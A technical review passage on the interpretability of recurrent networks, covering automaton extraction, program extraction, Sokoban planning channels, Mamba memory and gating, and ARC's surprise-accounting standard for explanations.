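An automaton based only on a network's answers does not show whether the network's hidden states are organised in the same way. Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2023), in *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth*, tested this on 1,350 plain recurrent networks, LSTMs and GRUs trained on languages that finite automata can recognise. They ran each network alongside the minimal automaton for its language and labelled every hidden state with the automaton's current state. They then clustered the hidden states without using the labels, trying four standard methods, and checked whether each cluster contained only one label.

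They scored the clusters by entropy, which is 0 bits if a cluster contains only one label and 1 bit if it mixes two labels equally. Several clusters can share a label without causing a problem, because minimisation can merge them. In most cases the clusters matched the automaton's states, especially in well-trained networks. The later version of the study, *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden-State Vectors and Semantic Structures* (Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues, 2024), added context-free languages, such as balanced brackets, and found that clustering was much less accurate on these. This is probably because they need a counter, so the number of states to separate grows with nesting depth. Muškardin and colleagues conclude that clustering is not a reliable way to simplify networks for tasks like natural language processing.

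### How states merge during training

If hidden states form groups, something in training must bring them together. Training scores a network only on its outputs for the short sequences in its training set. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, van Rossem and Saxe (2025) studied how a network trained this way can learn parity for sequences of any length. They trained a plain network with 100 units on all sequences of up to ten inputs and tested it on sequences of up to 10,000.

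After every round of training they extracted an automaton. They treated two sequences as reaching the same state if the network had the same hidden state after both, so they needed no boxes. The automaton had few states at first, then grew into a tree with a separate state for each training sequence, which amounts to memorising the data. When the training error reached zero, branches of the tree began to merge until the automaton was finite. At that moment the error fell for all sequence lengths.

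They explain the mergers by the continuity of the functions that the network computes. Suppose two histories require the same answers from now on, and the network is already right after one of them. Moving the other hidden state towards the first also moves its outputs towards the right answers, so gradient descent may pull the two states together. In their simplified model, two histories merge only if they require the same answers after every continuation in the training data and if

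C < N · G^{n−m}

Here N is the number of continuations, m is the length of the shorter history and n is the length of the shortest continuation. G measures how much the untrained network shrinks the distance between two states at each step, and C depends on the architecture. If G is 0.5 and n is 0, the right-hand side is 4N for a history of two inputs and 256N for one of eight. Longer histories should therefore merge more easily, and in the experiment mergers appeared only above a certain length. The network also needed enough data and small enough starting weights. Without these it fitted the training set but did no better than chance on sequences of length 100.

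All 103,460 pairs of histories that merged agreed on every future output. Not all the pairs that could have merged did so, and the final automaton therefore had redundant states. A network with two units shows how this can happen even when the answers are always right:

a_t = max(0, a_{t-1} + b_{t-1} − x_t)  
b_t = max(0, x_t − a_{t-1} − b_{t-1})

Both units start at 0, and the output is a + b, which is 1 after an odd number of 1s and 0 after an even number. This network visits only the states (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0). The states (0, 1) and (1, 0) both mean "odd", so one is redundant. When van Rossem and Saxe minimised the automaton from their trained network, it shrank in the same way to the two-state automaton for parity.

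That minimisation is the strongest evidence for the claim about sequences of any length. Van Rossem and Saxe also argue that a finite learned automaton must match the task if the training set contains all sequences up to a length equal to the number of states in the task's automaton, but sequences of that length aren't always enough. Parity has a two-state automaton, and an automaton that counts 1s correctly up to two but gives the wrong answer after the third agrees with it on all sequences of two inputs. The required length also depends on the size of the learned automaton. If two automata with j and k states agree on every sequence shorter than j + k, they agree on all sequences. A finite check can therefore support a claim about infinitely many sequences, provided the network's hidden states coincide and don't merely lie close together.

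The model of merging leaves out noise, regularisation and interactions among more than two states. Van Rossem and Saxe found similar results on random tasks defined by automata, but they warn that an automaton may not fully describe a network that handles more complex or continuous data.

### From automata to programs

An exact automaton can be too large to be useful. The register's four units have 81 possible states, and minimisation only reduces these to 35. The resulting table of 105 transitions is correct, but "keep the last four inputs and add them up" is easier to understand. The accumulator has no finite table, but a program can implement it in one line that adds the current input to a stored number.

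Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automated the translation of recurrent networks into Python programs. They first search for the smallest network that performs a task perfectly, then simplify its weights by changing the coordinates of the hidden state. Next they look at how the hidden states cluster. Clusters on a regular grid suggest that the network stores whole numbers, while a number of clusters that is a power of two suggests that it stores bits. Reading the hidden states this way turns the update rule and the readout into tables of whole numbers or bits, and they finally search for short formulas that reproduce the tables.

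One network added two binary numbers, reading one digit of each at a time. Its hidden states formed four clusters, one for each combination of an output digit and a carry digit. The extracted program takes the two input digits and the old carry. The new output digit is 1 if an odd number of these three digits are 1, and the new carry is 1 if at least two are. Children learn the same method for decimal numbers. Michaud and colleagues then used a verification tool to prove that the program adds any two binary numbers correctly, which testing on examples could not have shown.

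The method solved 32 of 62 tasks, all of which a recurrent network had already learned perfectly. For comparison, they gave GPT-4 Turbo, a leading language model at the time, examples of inputs and outputs and asked it to write the programs. It solved 30, and 13 tasks were solved only by the method based on networks. The method's failures had two main causes:

- In some networks the hidden states were close to a grid, but noise or non-linearity put a few wrong numbers into the tables, and no short formula fits a table with errors.
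- Other networks stored information in continuous values. This happened on the tasks that asked which number had appeared most often.

Even a correct program may not be readable. From a network that adds the last five numbers, Michaud and colleagues obtained two programs, one with the simplifying steps and one without. (The caption for these programs appears to swap the labels.) The readable program is the register with one more unit, written with the variables *a* to *e*. The other program contains lines such as

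next_b = b − c − d − e + x + 480

and gives the same sums. Only the coordinates differ, as when someone multiplies the register's state by an invertible matrix.

Michaud and colleagues counted a task as solved if the program's outputs were always correct. That doesn't test whether the program's variables match quantities the network uses. Their method gives some reason to think they do, because it derives the variables from the hidden states and the formulas from the network's own updates. A direct test, using causal abstraction, would be to change the carry in the hidden state during an addition and see whether the network's next digits change as the program predicts.

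### What a predictor has to remember

Many recurrent networks predict the next symbol instead of answering yes or no. Computational mechanics, a theory that grew out of work on predicting chaotic systems, extends the definition of a state to this case. Two pasts belong to the same causal state exactly when they give the same probabilities for all possible futures. According to *Taxonomy of Prediction* (2025), the machine built from these states is the smallest optimal predictor. *Computational Mechanics* proves that no other set of states predicts better. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) notes that researchers in different fields arrived at this idea independently.

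Suppose a source sends bits in groups of three. The first two bits in each group are fair coin tosses, and the third is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. A predictor that knows where each group starts needs five states.

| Bits seen in the current group | Chance that the next bit is 1 |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 00 or 11 | 0% |
| 01 or 10 | 100% |

The pasts 00 and 11 can share a state because they lead to the same predictions about everything that comes later. The pasts 0 and 1 need separate states even though they give the same probabilities for the next bit, because if that bit is 0, the third bit will be 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. An optimal predictor therefore has to remember the first bit, even though it doesn't help predict the second.

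The number of causal states can also be infinite. The source that Torre and colleagues' network imitated switches at random between two hidden conditions. An optimal predictor must track the probability that the source is in each condition. This probability distribution, called a belief state, can take infinitely many values. *Complexity-calibrated Benchmarks for Machine Learning Reveal When Next-Generation Reservoir Computer Predictions Succeed* (2023) shows how to calculate the lowest error rate any predictor can reach, so trained networks can be judged against it even when no finite automaton would be optimal.

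A recurrent network that predicts optimally at every step must have different hidden states for pasts in different causal states, though it may also retain more than this minimum. The studies of parity and of clustering provide the evidence that training brings recurrent networks close to the minimum. They are relevant because each state of a minimal automaton is a group of pasts with the same future answers, but their tasks have definite answers and no probabilities.

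For belief states, the clearest evidence comes from transformers. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) reports that a small transformer's internal activity contains a linear map of the belief states for the source it was trained on, including differences between them that don't affect the prediction of the next symbol. But *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) proves that learning to predict the next symbol doesn't guarantee this. The information that reaches a network's output layer may be enough to predict the next symbol without amounting to a belief state. A transformer can recover the missing information from earlier symbols, but a recurrent network has to keep it somewhere in its hidden state.

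### How the weights realise the automaton

Two networks can match the same automaton exactly and still work differently. Consider a single unit that starts at 0 and follows the rule

h_t = tanh(2h_{t-1} + 3x_t)

In absolute value, the old value contributes less than 2 and an input of −1 or +1 contributes 3, so any nonzero input determines the sign of the new value. An input of 0 leaves the sign unchanged. In exact arithmetic, this unit and the halver both implement the three-state automaton that stores the last nonzero input.

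The tanh unit and the halver differ in how they preserve the sign during a run of 0s. The tanh unit settles at a stable fixed point, at about 0.96 or −0.96. The halver's value shrinks by half at every step, so after a +1 and seven 0s it is about 0.008. A disturbance of −0.01 would then change the halver's answer, whereas the tanh unit would return to 0.96. Even without a disturbance, 32-bit arithmetic rounds the halver's value to exactly 0 at the 150th 0, which changes its answer from yes to no.

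Trained networks have similar problems. *Constructing Deterministic Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Omlin and Giles, 1996) attributes their poor performance on long strings to unstable learned states, and attributes the instability to the units' S-shaped response together with the recurrent connections. An automaton extracted from such a network does not show this instability, because the automaton's states never drift. An engineer who wants to predict when the network will stop following the automaton, or to repair the network, has to know how the weights keep each state stable.

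## Two larger cases: a Sokoban-playing network and recurrent language models

Tracing how weights maintain a memory is much harder in a network with a million weights than in one with three. A recurrent network with 1.29 million parameters that plays Sokoban has become a test case. In this puzzle game, the player pushes boxes through a small maze onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable.

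### From behaviour to probes

Guez and colleagues introduced the network's architecture, DRC, in 2019. For *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues trained a copy on 900,000 levels by reinforcement learning, with rewards for placing boxes and finishing levels and a small penalty for every step. Nobody gave it a model of the game or a planning procedure.

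The network's hidden state keeps the layout of the board. It has 96 channels, 32 in each of three LSTM layers, and each channel is a grid with one value per square. Each layer applies the same small blocks of weights, called kernels, to every square, and a kernel combines the values on that square and the eight around it. The network runs through its three layers three times before each move.

Guez and colleagues argued that the network plans, based on its behaviour. It learned from relatively little data, handled different numbers of boxes and performed better with more time to compute. Six extra steps before the first move raised its solve rate by 4.7 percent. (Taufeeque and colleagues give six steps in 2024 but ten in a later paper.) But extra computation might also help a network that only follows rules of thumb.

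Taufeeque and colleagues therefore looked for the plan itself, meaning a sequence of future actions that a simple probe can read from the hidden state and that an experimenter can alter by changing that state. They trained probes on difficult levels, then made the smallest change to the state that would push a probe's output past a chosen threshold. The table gives each probe's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, and the percentage of cases in which the intervention changed the agent's action as intended. In the last column, a case counts as a success if any of the alternatives worked.

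| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Action changed, average | Action changed, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction in which a box will leave a square | 86.4 | 49.3 | 82.5 |
| Direction in which the agent will leave a square | 72.3 | 7.1 | 20.7 |
| Which box the agent will move next | 74.2 | 5.5 | 15.1 |
| Which target it will fill next | 54.3 | 4.6 | 13.2 |

The box probe predicted moves up to 50 steps ahead with over 90 percent accuracy, and changing the state along the probe's direction often changed what the agent did. The probe for the next box also predicted fairly well, but intervening with it had almost no effect.

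The probe results also suggested why extra time helps. The agent sometimes walks in a circle before an irreversible push. During these detours, the plan decoded by the probes changed 60 percent faster than at other times.

According to Taufeeque and colleagues, Bush and colleagues (2025) independently used probes to find a plan, on simpler handmade levels. The way the plan grew led them to suggest that the network searches forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. These studies made it likely that the hidden state contains a plan that guides the agent, but they did not show how the weights construct it.

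### Path channels

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, inspected all 96 channels by hand, without needing probes. They found that many channels each represent movement in one direction, and they call these path channels. For example, if the "box right" channel has a high value on a square, the network plans to push a box right from that square.

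To test the labels, the researchers changed the channels' values during 10,000 moves and counted how often they could make the agent take a different action.

| Group | Channels | What a high value marks | Successful interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | A square from which a box will move in one direction | 86.3% |
| Agent movement | 10 | A square from which the agent will move in one direction | 53.2% |
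| Combined paths | 29 | Movement in two or more directions | – |
| Next action at the agent's square | 4 | The agent's next move | 98.9% |
| Next action on all squares | 4 | The agent's next move | 99.7% |
| Objects | 8 | Mostly targets, sometimes boxes or the agent | – |
| No label | 21 | Unknown | – |

The near-perfect scores are weak evidence about planning, because the next-action channels feed the network's output almost directly. The box channels are more informative, since the plan has to pass through several other channels before it affects the agent. Their score of 86.3 percent is within the margin of error of the earlier box probe's 82.5 percent, so their advantage over the probe is mainly simplicity. The channels for the agent's own moves clearly did better than the probe, but they matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box.

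Taufeeque and colleagues used an ablation to test whether the path channels carry the plan from one step to the next. They set the stored values of a group of channels to zero, then let the network recompute those channels from the image and the remaining channels. The ablation therefore removes only the stored information that the network can't recompute. Ablating the 59 path channels (box, agent and combined) cut the solve rate by 57.6 percent, while ablating the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5 percent. Group size doesn't explain the difference, because ablating 37 randomly chosen path channels still cut the solve rate by 41.3 percent.

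Some path channels cover roughly the next ten steps, and others cover the period from 10 to 50 steps ahead. This lets the network plan two moves from the same square. If one box must move right from a square and another must later move down from it, a long-term channel holds the downward move. The short-term "right" channel suppresses the short-term "down" channel until the first push is over, and then the downward move transfers to the short-term "down" channel.

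An LSTM's memory cell is usually described as preserving information, but replacing its stored values with their averages at the start of every step lowered performance by only 21 percent. Doing the same to the forget gate lowered it by less than 3 percent, while doing it to the layer's output h left the network unable to solve any level. Most of the plan therefore passes from step to step through h and the recurrent kernels.

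### How the weights build a plan

The layers that first process the image are linear, so one can multiply their weights with the weights that follow to get a single kernel from the image to a channel. These kernels start a plan by adding activation near boxes, targets and the agent. Kernels between the path channels then extend the plan.

In a simplified example, a corridor has six squares, with the box on square 1 and the target on square 6, and only the "box right" channel matters. The image kernels activate square 1, where the box is, and square 5, from which a push would move the box onto the target. At every update, a forward kernel copies activation one square to the right and a backward kernel copies it one square to the left.

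| Update | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 | Square 5 | Square 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The plan is complete after two updates, but it would take four with only the forward kernel and the activation at the box. The forward kernel would also copy activation onto square 6, which would push the box past the target, but the target adds a negative value that cancels this activation. Boxes and walls stop plans in the same way.

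Separate kernels produce turns by copying activation from one direction's channel to another's. These kernels are weaker than the ones that extend a plan in a straight line, so a plan usually turns only when it can't continue straight.

The same kernels let the network abandon a dead end. A wall puts a negative value at the end of the path, and the kernels copy it back along the path, weakening the plan until an alternative can replace it. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this on a level where the plan ran into a wall. When they made the negative values near the wall positive, the network kept the failed plan and drew a path through the wall. They repeated the intervention on cases from 512 levels where a plan had suddenly weakened next to a negative value. It prevented the weakening in 85.1 percent of cases in the long-term channels but only 48.9 percent in the short-term ones. They attribute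 the lower figure to other uses of negative values in the short-term channels.

One such use is choosing between plans. When two short-term channels represent different directions for a box on the same square, each inhibits the other, and the slightly stronger one soon suppresses the weaker. On a level with two equally good paths, setting the kernels between the "down" and "right" channels to zero left both plans active.

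The network usually takes the shortest path, but nothing in its kernels measures path length. A short path normally wins because its two ends meet sooner. The mechanism therefore implies that a longer path should be able to win if given a head start, which one wouldn't expect from watching the network. Taufeeque and colleagues drew two unfinished plans into the starting state of a level, one for a path of 13 squares and one for a path of 7. When both plans were two squares short of the target, the network chose the longer path. When the longer plan was three squares short and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter path.

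They also used the mechanism to fix a failure. The network was trained on levels of 10 by 10 squares, and on a 40 by 40 level its plan faded after 10 to 15 squares. If the kernels are too weak to carry a plan that far, strengthening them should help, and multiplying recurrent weights by a constant let the network solve such a level. The main text gives the constant as 1.4, but the appendix gives it as 1.2 and shows the network getting stuck in a loop at 1.4 on a 40 by 40 level.

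This repair is less specific evidence than it seems, because Taufeeque and colleagues scaled the kernels that update the hidden state in general, and scaling only those of the path channels worked less well. They also had to replace the network's readout, which fits only 10 by 10 boards, with a probe that chooses the same action about 78 percent of the time.

### How complete the Sokoban account is

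Taufeeque and colleagues checked four more networks trained from different random starting weights. An automatic method found 28 to 36 planning channels in each, compared with 38 in the original network. All four had similar kernels for extending plans, and most showed clear competition between directions. The automatic labels agreed only moderately with the manual ones in the original network, so the exact counts matter less than the shared pattern.

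The table compares the account with the items that an explanation of a computation over time has to state.

| What to state | What the study shows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| What the state stores | Planned moves of the boxes and the agent | The content of 21 channels |
| In what form | Values on squares in the path channels | Simple labels predict these values only roughly, with a correlation of 0.66 for box channels |
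| How the network writes it | Image kernels start plans and recurrent kernels extend them | – |
| How the network keeps it | Mostly through h and the recurrent kernels | What the memory cell adds on the levels that need it |
| What changes it | Obstacles, competing plans and moves already made | When the network switches from one box to another |
| How the readout uses it | Box plans set agent plans, which set the next action | – |
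| For which inputs this holds | Levels of the size used in training, and some larger ones | Why tiny, seemingly irrelevant changes to a level can change the plan |
| With what error | Success rates for separate interventions | How often the whole description predicts the network's moves |

The last row shows the most serious gap. Taufeeque and colleagues don't report turning their description into a program and running it on Sokoban levels. Such a program would need a rule for switching between boxes, and they don't have one. The interventions show that the parts work roughly as described, but they don't measure what share of the network's choices the parts together explain.

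It is also unclear whether the network searches. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues defined search as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the best. They concluded with low confidence that the network does not do this, because they found no sign that it assigned values to competing plans. A year later they found competing plans and a way of selecting among them, and they likened the strength of a path's activation to an estimate of its value. They now call the network a mesa-optimiser, a term from AI safety for a trained system that pursues a goal through internal reasoning.

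The evidence that the network represents competing plans is strong, but the evidence that it evaluates them is weaker. Targets raise a plan's activation and obstacles lower it, so the activation tracks whether the plan can work. But it doesn't reflect the penalty for each step, and the network chose the longer path when the plan for that path reached the target more strongly. This counts as search if search requires only selecting among represented plans, but probably not if it requires comparing predicted rewards.

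### Readable gates in Mamba

Some recurrent language models make part of their memory easier to inspect. In Mamba, every layer has its own recurrent state. For a single state variable, the layer computes

h_t = e^{Δ_t A} · h_{t−1} + Δ_t B_t · x_t  
y_t = C_t · h_t

Here x_t is the layer's input for the current token, a word or piece of a word. A is a learned negative number, so the decay term e^{Δ_t A} is between 0 and 1. B_t determines what the layer writes to the state, and C_t determines what the layer reads from the state. The layer computes B_t, C_t and the gate Δ_t from x_t, which is why these models are called selective state-space models.

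The gate controls both how much of the old state the layer keeps and how much new input it writes, like the update gate of a GRU. If A is −1 and the gate is 0.1, the layer keeps about 90 percent of the old state and adds 0.1 · B_t x_t. If the gate is 3, the layer keeps only 5 percent and adds 3 · B_t x_t.

A researcher can print all these values, but there are many of them. *Beyond State Capacity* (Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026) studies an 8-billion-parameter Mamba model with 56 layers, each with 128 parallel parts called heads. Every head has its own gate, so there are 7,168 gate values per token, and the states together contain about 59 million numbers.

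Readable gates are useful for building an explanation, but even a short printout of them wouldn't show what the written vectors represent. It also wouldn't show why a gate opened. Suppose a gate opens for the digits of one phone number in a list. It may have opened because the prompt asked for that number or because the number came first, and its value is the same in both cases. The value shows only how strongly the layer wrote something. To explain why the gate opened, we would also need to understand x_t, which the gate depends on and which itself depends on everything that earlier layers have computed and stored.

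### Location: where Mamba can be steered

Mohan and colleagues looked for the parts of Mamba that limit its performance. In a model with 130 million parameters, they identified layer 20 as a bottleneck because a measure of how the layer uses its parameters spiked there. They then selected 668 of the layer's 768 components, multiplied 435 of these by 5 and another 155 by 2, and left the rest unchanged. This intervention changes more than three-quarters of the layer's components, so it doesn't locate the problem very precisely.

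The control experiment by Mohan and colleagues is also weaker than their headline gains suggest. On a test of following instructions, the unmodified model scored 72.5 percent. Amplifying the selected components left the score unchanged, while amplifying random components lowered it to 67 percent and amplifying neighbouring layers lowered it to between 59 and 69 percent. Elsewhere, they report an average gain of 23.32 percent for Mamba and a largest gain of 17.5 percent, which can't both be right if they use the same scale.

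*Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model* (Mabrok and Zafari, 2025) instead uses the decay, write and read terms to calculate, for each layer, how strongly each token can affect later states and outputs. In three Mamba models, recent tokens had more influence than distant ones, and most of the influence was in the middle and late layers. Like an input attribution, this score indicates which tokens matter but not what the model does with them.

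### Content: what the recurrent state keeps

Hossain, Logan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders*, studied what information the state loses by trying to reconstruct whole texts from it. They ran unmodified Mamba models on passages of 4 to 256 tokens and trained a second Mamba model, the decoder, to write out each passage from only the final states. The table gives the results for the 130-million-parameter model at 256 tokens, on a scale where 100 means a complete overlap of words.

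| Type of text | Overlap with the original |
|---|---|
| Web pages | 69.7 |
| Tweets in Standard American English | 65.3 |
| The same tweets in African American Vernacular English | 59.7 |
| Mathematics problems | 41.6 |
| Random numbers | 0.5 |

In news text, the reconstructions omitted 50.8 percent of numbers and 35.8 percent of tokens in the names of organisations. With a larger model of 1.4 billion parameters, these figures fell to 22.7 and 12.3 percent. Hossain and colleagues note that any given number is rare in Mamba's training data, which may be why the model retains numbers poorly.

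A successful reconstruction is firm evidence that the state contained the text, but a failed one could be due to the decoder. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that their method reproduces known results, such as worse memory for longer passages. Those results don't show that the method works for numbers. The decoder is a Mamba model trained on similar text, so it may write rare numbers badly even when the state contains them. A decoder trained on text full of numbers would better test whether the state contains them.

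Their results on token position are also unclear. They write that the reconstructions omitted early tokens up to six times as often as late ones, but the caption of the figure they cite describes more errors at later positions.

A language model also has to hold concepts that never appear in the text. To complete "The US state where the Space Needle is located shares its northern border with", it may help the model to identify Seattle before it answers "Canada". Such a concept could be in the recurrent states or in the residual stream, a vector for the current token that passes through the layers, each of which adds its output to it. The model builds a new residual stream for every token, so information that lasts across tokens has to be in the recurrent states.

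Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, searched both the recurrent states and the residual streams of several Mamba models. They calculated how a small change in either one would affect the model's final layer, averaged this over 1,000 text samples, and used the result to translate the model's activity into a ranking of words. A concept scores close to 1 if it reliably appears near the top of the ranking. The table gives scores for five of the six types of task they tried on a Mamba-2 model with 2.7 billion parameters.

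| Task | Residual stream | Recurrent state | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with an intermediate step | 0.475 | 0.557 | 0.679 |
| Order of arithmetic operations | 0.460 | 0.795 | 0.807 |
| Correcting typing errors | 0.303 | 0.706 | 0.714 |
| Word association | 0.058 | 0.237 | 0.231 |
| Poetry | 0.029 | 0.101 | 0.114 |

The state did better than the residual stream on all six types, and combining them usually helped. In the Space Needle example, Seattle ranked first in the state of one layer from the word "Needle" to the end of the prompt. In the residual stream, it dropped out of the top 100 in every layer while the model processed "its northern border", and returned at the last token. But on a question about the month whose birthstone is emerald, May became readable in the residual stream and never entered the state's top 100, and the model still answered correctly.

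Wang and Reid then tried to replace one concept with another. If a is the direction for the old word and b the direction for the new one, their most successful method changes the activity x to

x_new = x + |x · a| · (b − a)

When the task was only to name something, such as a country, this method put the new word among Mamba-2's five most likely outputs in 333 of 335 trials. An earlier method, which exchanges the amounts of a and b, did so in 114. But the translation picks out direction b because b makes the new word more likely, so the result confirms that the translation works, but not that the model uses b when it reasons.

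A better test is whether the model can use the new concept in a further step. If an experimenter replaces Brazil with Mexico in a question about a country's language, the answer should become Spanish. With the earlier method, Mamba-2 gave the requested answer in only 7 of 90 trials, partly because it had answered only 25 of the 90 original questions correctly. With the stronger method, the models often output the new concept itself, "Mexico" instead of "Spanish". In a Mamba-3 model, changing only the state gave the requested answer in 16 of 90 trials, but changing the state and the residual stream together gave it in none. Wang and Reid have good evidence about where concepts are readable, but the models mostly don't use the edited concepts in further steps.

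### Mechanism: why retrieval fails

Mamba models are worse than transformers at finding a particular item in a long text. The usual explanation is that a state of fixed size can't hold everything. Yarden and colleagues tested this with a prompt that names a person, lists a phone book, and then asks for that person's number. Because the name comes first, the model needs to store only one number, so lack of space shouldn't matter. Accuracy still fell as the phone book grew.

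They then put the word "target" in front of the right entry. This more than doubled the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on long phone books. The two versions of the prompt are otherwise identical, so comparing them can show where the process goes wrong.

Without the flag, the gates distinguished less well between the digits of the right number and those of other numbers. To test whether this caused the errors, Yarden and colleagues copied the gate values for the ten digits of the right number from the flagged run into the unflagged one. Accuracy rose almost to the flagged level. Copying the unflagged values into the flagged run lowered accuracy to the unflagged level. Multiplying the same gates by a constant could bring accuracy close to 100 percent or close to zero. The experimenters have to know which entry is right, so this isn't a practical repair.

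So the gates determine whether the model retains the number. To find out why they fail to open, Yarden and colleagues trained probes to predict from each layer's activity whether a token belonged to the requested entry. The probes could do this after one or two layers with the flag, but without it their accuracy levelled off only after nearly ten. The gates lagged by several more layers.

They then copied the flagged gate values into only the first layer, then the first two, and so on. Most of the improvement came from early and middle layers, including some where the entry's relevance could already be read from the token's activity but not yet from the gates. Some of the layers that should have stored the number have already processed it by the time the gates respond to the question.

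According to Yarden and colleagues, Bick and colleagues (2025) had traced retrieval to a few specialised heads, and Ye and colleagues (2025) had traced fading long-range memory to one class of channels. The phone-book study goes beyond identifying the components responsible by describing the order of events and showing by intervention that one event, the opening of the gates, controls the result. The evidence for the delay itself comes mostly from probes, and the study covers only two Mamba-2 models and one artificial task.

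The account also doesn't describe how the early layers compare each name in the phone book with the one in the question, or establish why the comparison takes so many layers. Yarden and colleagues suggest that training may give too little practice in using distant context, or that the architecture is at fault because each gate depends only on the current token's vector. Different training data might fix the first problem, while fixing the second would require giving the gates another source of information.

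## When an explanation is complete

Every account so far leaves something out. Taufeeque and colleagues, for example, left 21 of the Sokoban network's channels unlabeled. The full list of a network's weights, together with its update rule and readout, has no gaps, since anyone who has it can work out the output for every input. If completeness only meant leaving nothing out, no explanation could be better than this list, so a useful standard must also penalize length.

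### What is wrong with the full list

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call the record of everything a network computes on a given input a "straightforward explanation". They accept that this record meets all four of their requirements for a mechanistic explanation, so a good explanation must differ from it in some other way.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi object mainly that the record compresses nothing and treats every input separately. For example, a printout of the accumulator's run on (+1, −1) doesn't help predict its run on (+1, −1, 0), even though an input of 0 never changes the accumulator's value. They add that a small change to one weight usually makes no difference to a network's performance, so many of the details in the record could have been different.

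### Explaining a network by estimating its accuracy

In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposed a standard that penalizes longer explanations. Training adjusts a network to reduce its loss, a number that measures how badly it performs. ARC treats an explanation of a trained network as a mechanistic estimate of this loss, meaning one deduced from the network's structure. For the AlgZoo networks, ARC estimates accuracy instead, because accuracy and loss are closely related.

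Because the register drops the first of five inputs, one can deduce that it is right on about 86 percent of the 243 possible five-input sequences. Someone who instead tested it on ten random sequences would see ten correct answers about one time in five, and might conclude that it never errs.

A researcher at ARC, writing in a personal capacity in June 2026, admits that the organisation has no clear definition of "mechanistic". Its usual rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Under this rule, ten correct answers are not evidence about the other 233. Someone who knew nothing else about the register would guess that half of those 233 are right, which gives an overall estimate of 52 percent. To improve on this estimate without checking many more sequences, they would have to learn how the register works.

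ARC judges estimates in two ways. One is to compare their squared error with that of sampling, for the same amount of computation. If p is the true accuracy, N random tests have an average squared error of

p(1 − p)/N

With 100 tests, an estimate of the register's accuracy would typically be off by about 3.5 percentage points. Reducing this to 0.35 points would take 10,000 tests. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) introduced the matching sampling principle, the conjecture that some mechanistic method can do at least as well as sampling on any budget, given suitable advice about the network. A single estimate could be right by luck, so ARC averages the error over many networks, such as copies of one network with noise added to the weights.

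The other way, surprise accounting, measures in bits how surprising the network's accuracy is. A check that could equally well have gone either way costs 1 bit, and a result that had a chance of 1 in 2^k costs k bits. The total has two parts:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

ARC considers a network fully understood when this total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation used to select it. That number measures roughly how far training had to narrow down the possible weights, and it can't exceed the number of bits needed to store the weights.

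The accumulator is right on all 120 sequences of up to four inputs. Checking the answers one by one, as if they were unrelated, takes 120 bits, and including sequences of five inputs raises this to 363. Both totals are too high, because the accumulator's three weights take up only 96 bits if each is a 32-bit number. The argument that the unit holds the running sum takes fewer bits. It requires the recurrent weight to be exactly 1, which takes at most about 32 bits, and the other two weights to be positive, which takes 2. These 34 bits cover sequences of every length. The list of weights alone explains none of the accuracy, because working out the accuracy from the weights takes either an argument like this one or a run on every input.

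### Ten parameters and forty bits

ARC analysed three recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence, and applied both measures to the two smaller ones. The numbers come at random from a normal distribution centred on zero. The smallest network has two units and reads two numbers, so it only has to find the smaller one. After some rescaling that changes no output, its units a and b follow the rules

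a_t = ReLU(x_t − p·a_{t-1} + q·b_{t-1})  
b_t = ReLU(−x_t + r·a_{t-1} − s·b_{t-1})

ReLU replaces negative values with 0. The weights p and s are between 0 and 1, and q and r are at least 1. The readout gives each position a score, and the network outputs the position with the higher score.

If p, q, r and s were all exactly 1, then after the network reads two numbers, a would hold x_2 − x_1 if that is positive, and b would hold x_1 − x_2 if that is positive. The active unit would then show which number is smaller. ARC built this version by hand, and it is always right.

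The trained network's weights are slightly off. Let D be the score for the second position minus the score for the first, so D should be positive when x_1 is larger. Unit a lowers D and unit b raises it. Because ReLU is made of two straight pieces, the input plane divides into six wedges. Within each wedge, D = c_1·x_1 − c_2·x_2, with both coefficients positive. The table shows the three wedges where x_1 is positive, and the other three are similar.

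| Where x_2 lies | Active units | c_1 divided by c_2 | Sign of D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above r·x_1 | a only | p, so at most 1 | Negative, which is correct |
| Between p·x_1 and r·x_1 | Both | Almost exactly 1 | Correct except very close to x_1 = x_2 |
| Below p·x_1 | b only | r, so at least 1 | Positive, which is correct |

The network can make mistakes only in the wedges where both units are active, because these contain the line x_1 = x_2, where the answer has to change. The two coefficients there are equal to within about 1 part in 2^11, so the network's answer changes along a line very close to the right one, and errors occur only in the two slivers between these lines. Normally distributed inputs are equally likely to lie in every direction from the origin, so the error rate is the share of a full circle that the slivers take up. This is about 1 in 2π × 2^11, or 1 in 13,000, which is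 very close to the measured rate. Estimating the rate this precisely by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of tests.

The estimate leaves almost no surprise, so nearly all the bits come from the checks that ARC made along the way.

| Check | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of all 10 parameters, and whether p, q, r and s are above or below 1 | 14 |
| Which coefficient is larger in each of the four wedges with one active unit | 4 |
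| That the coefficients nearly match in the two wedges with both units active, at 11 bits each | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

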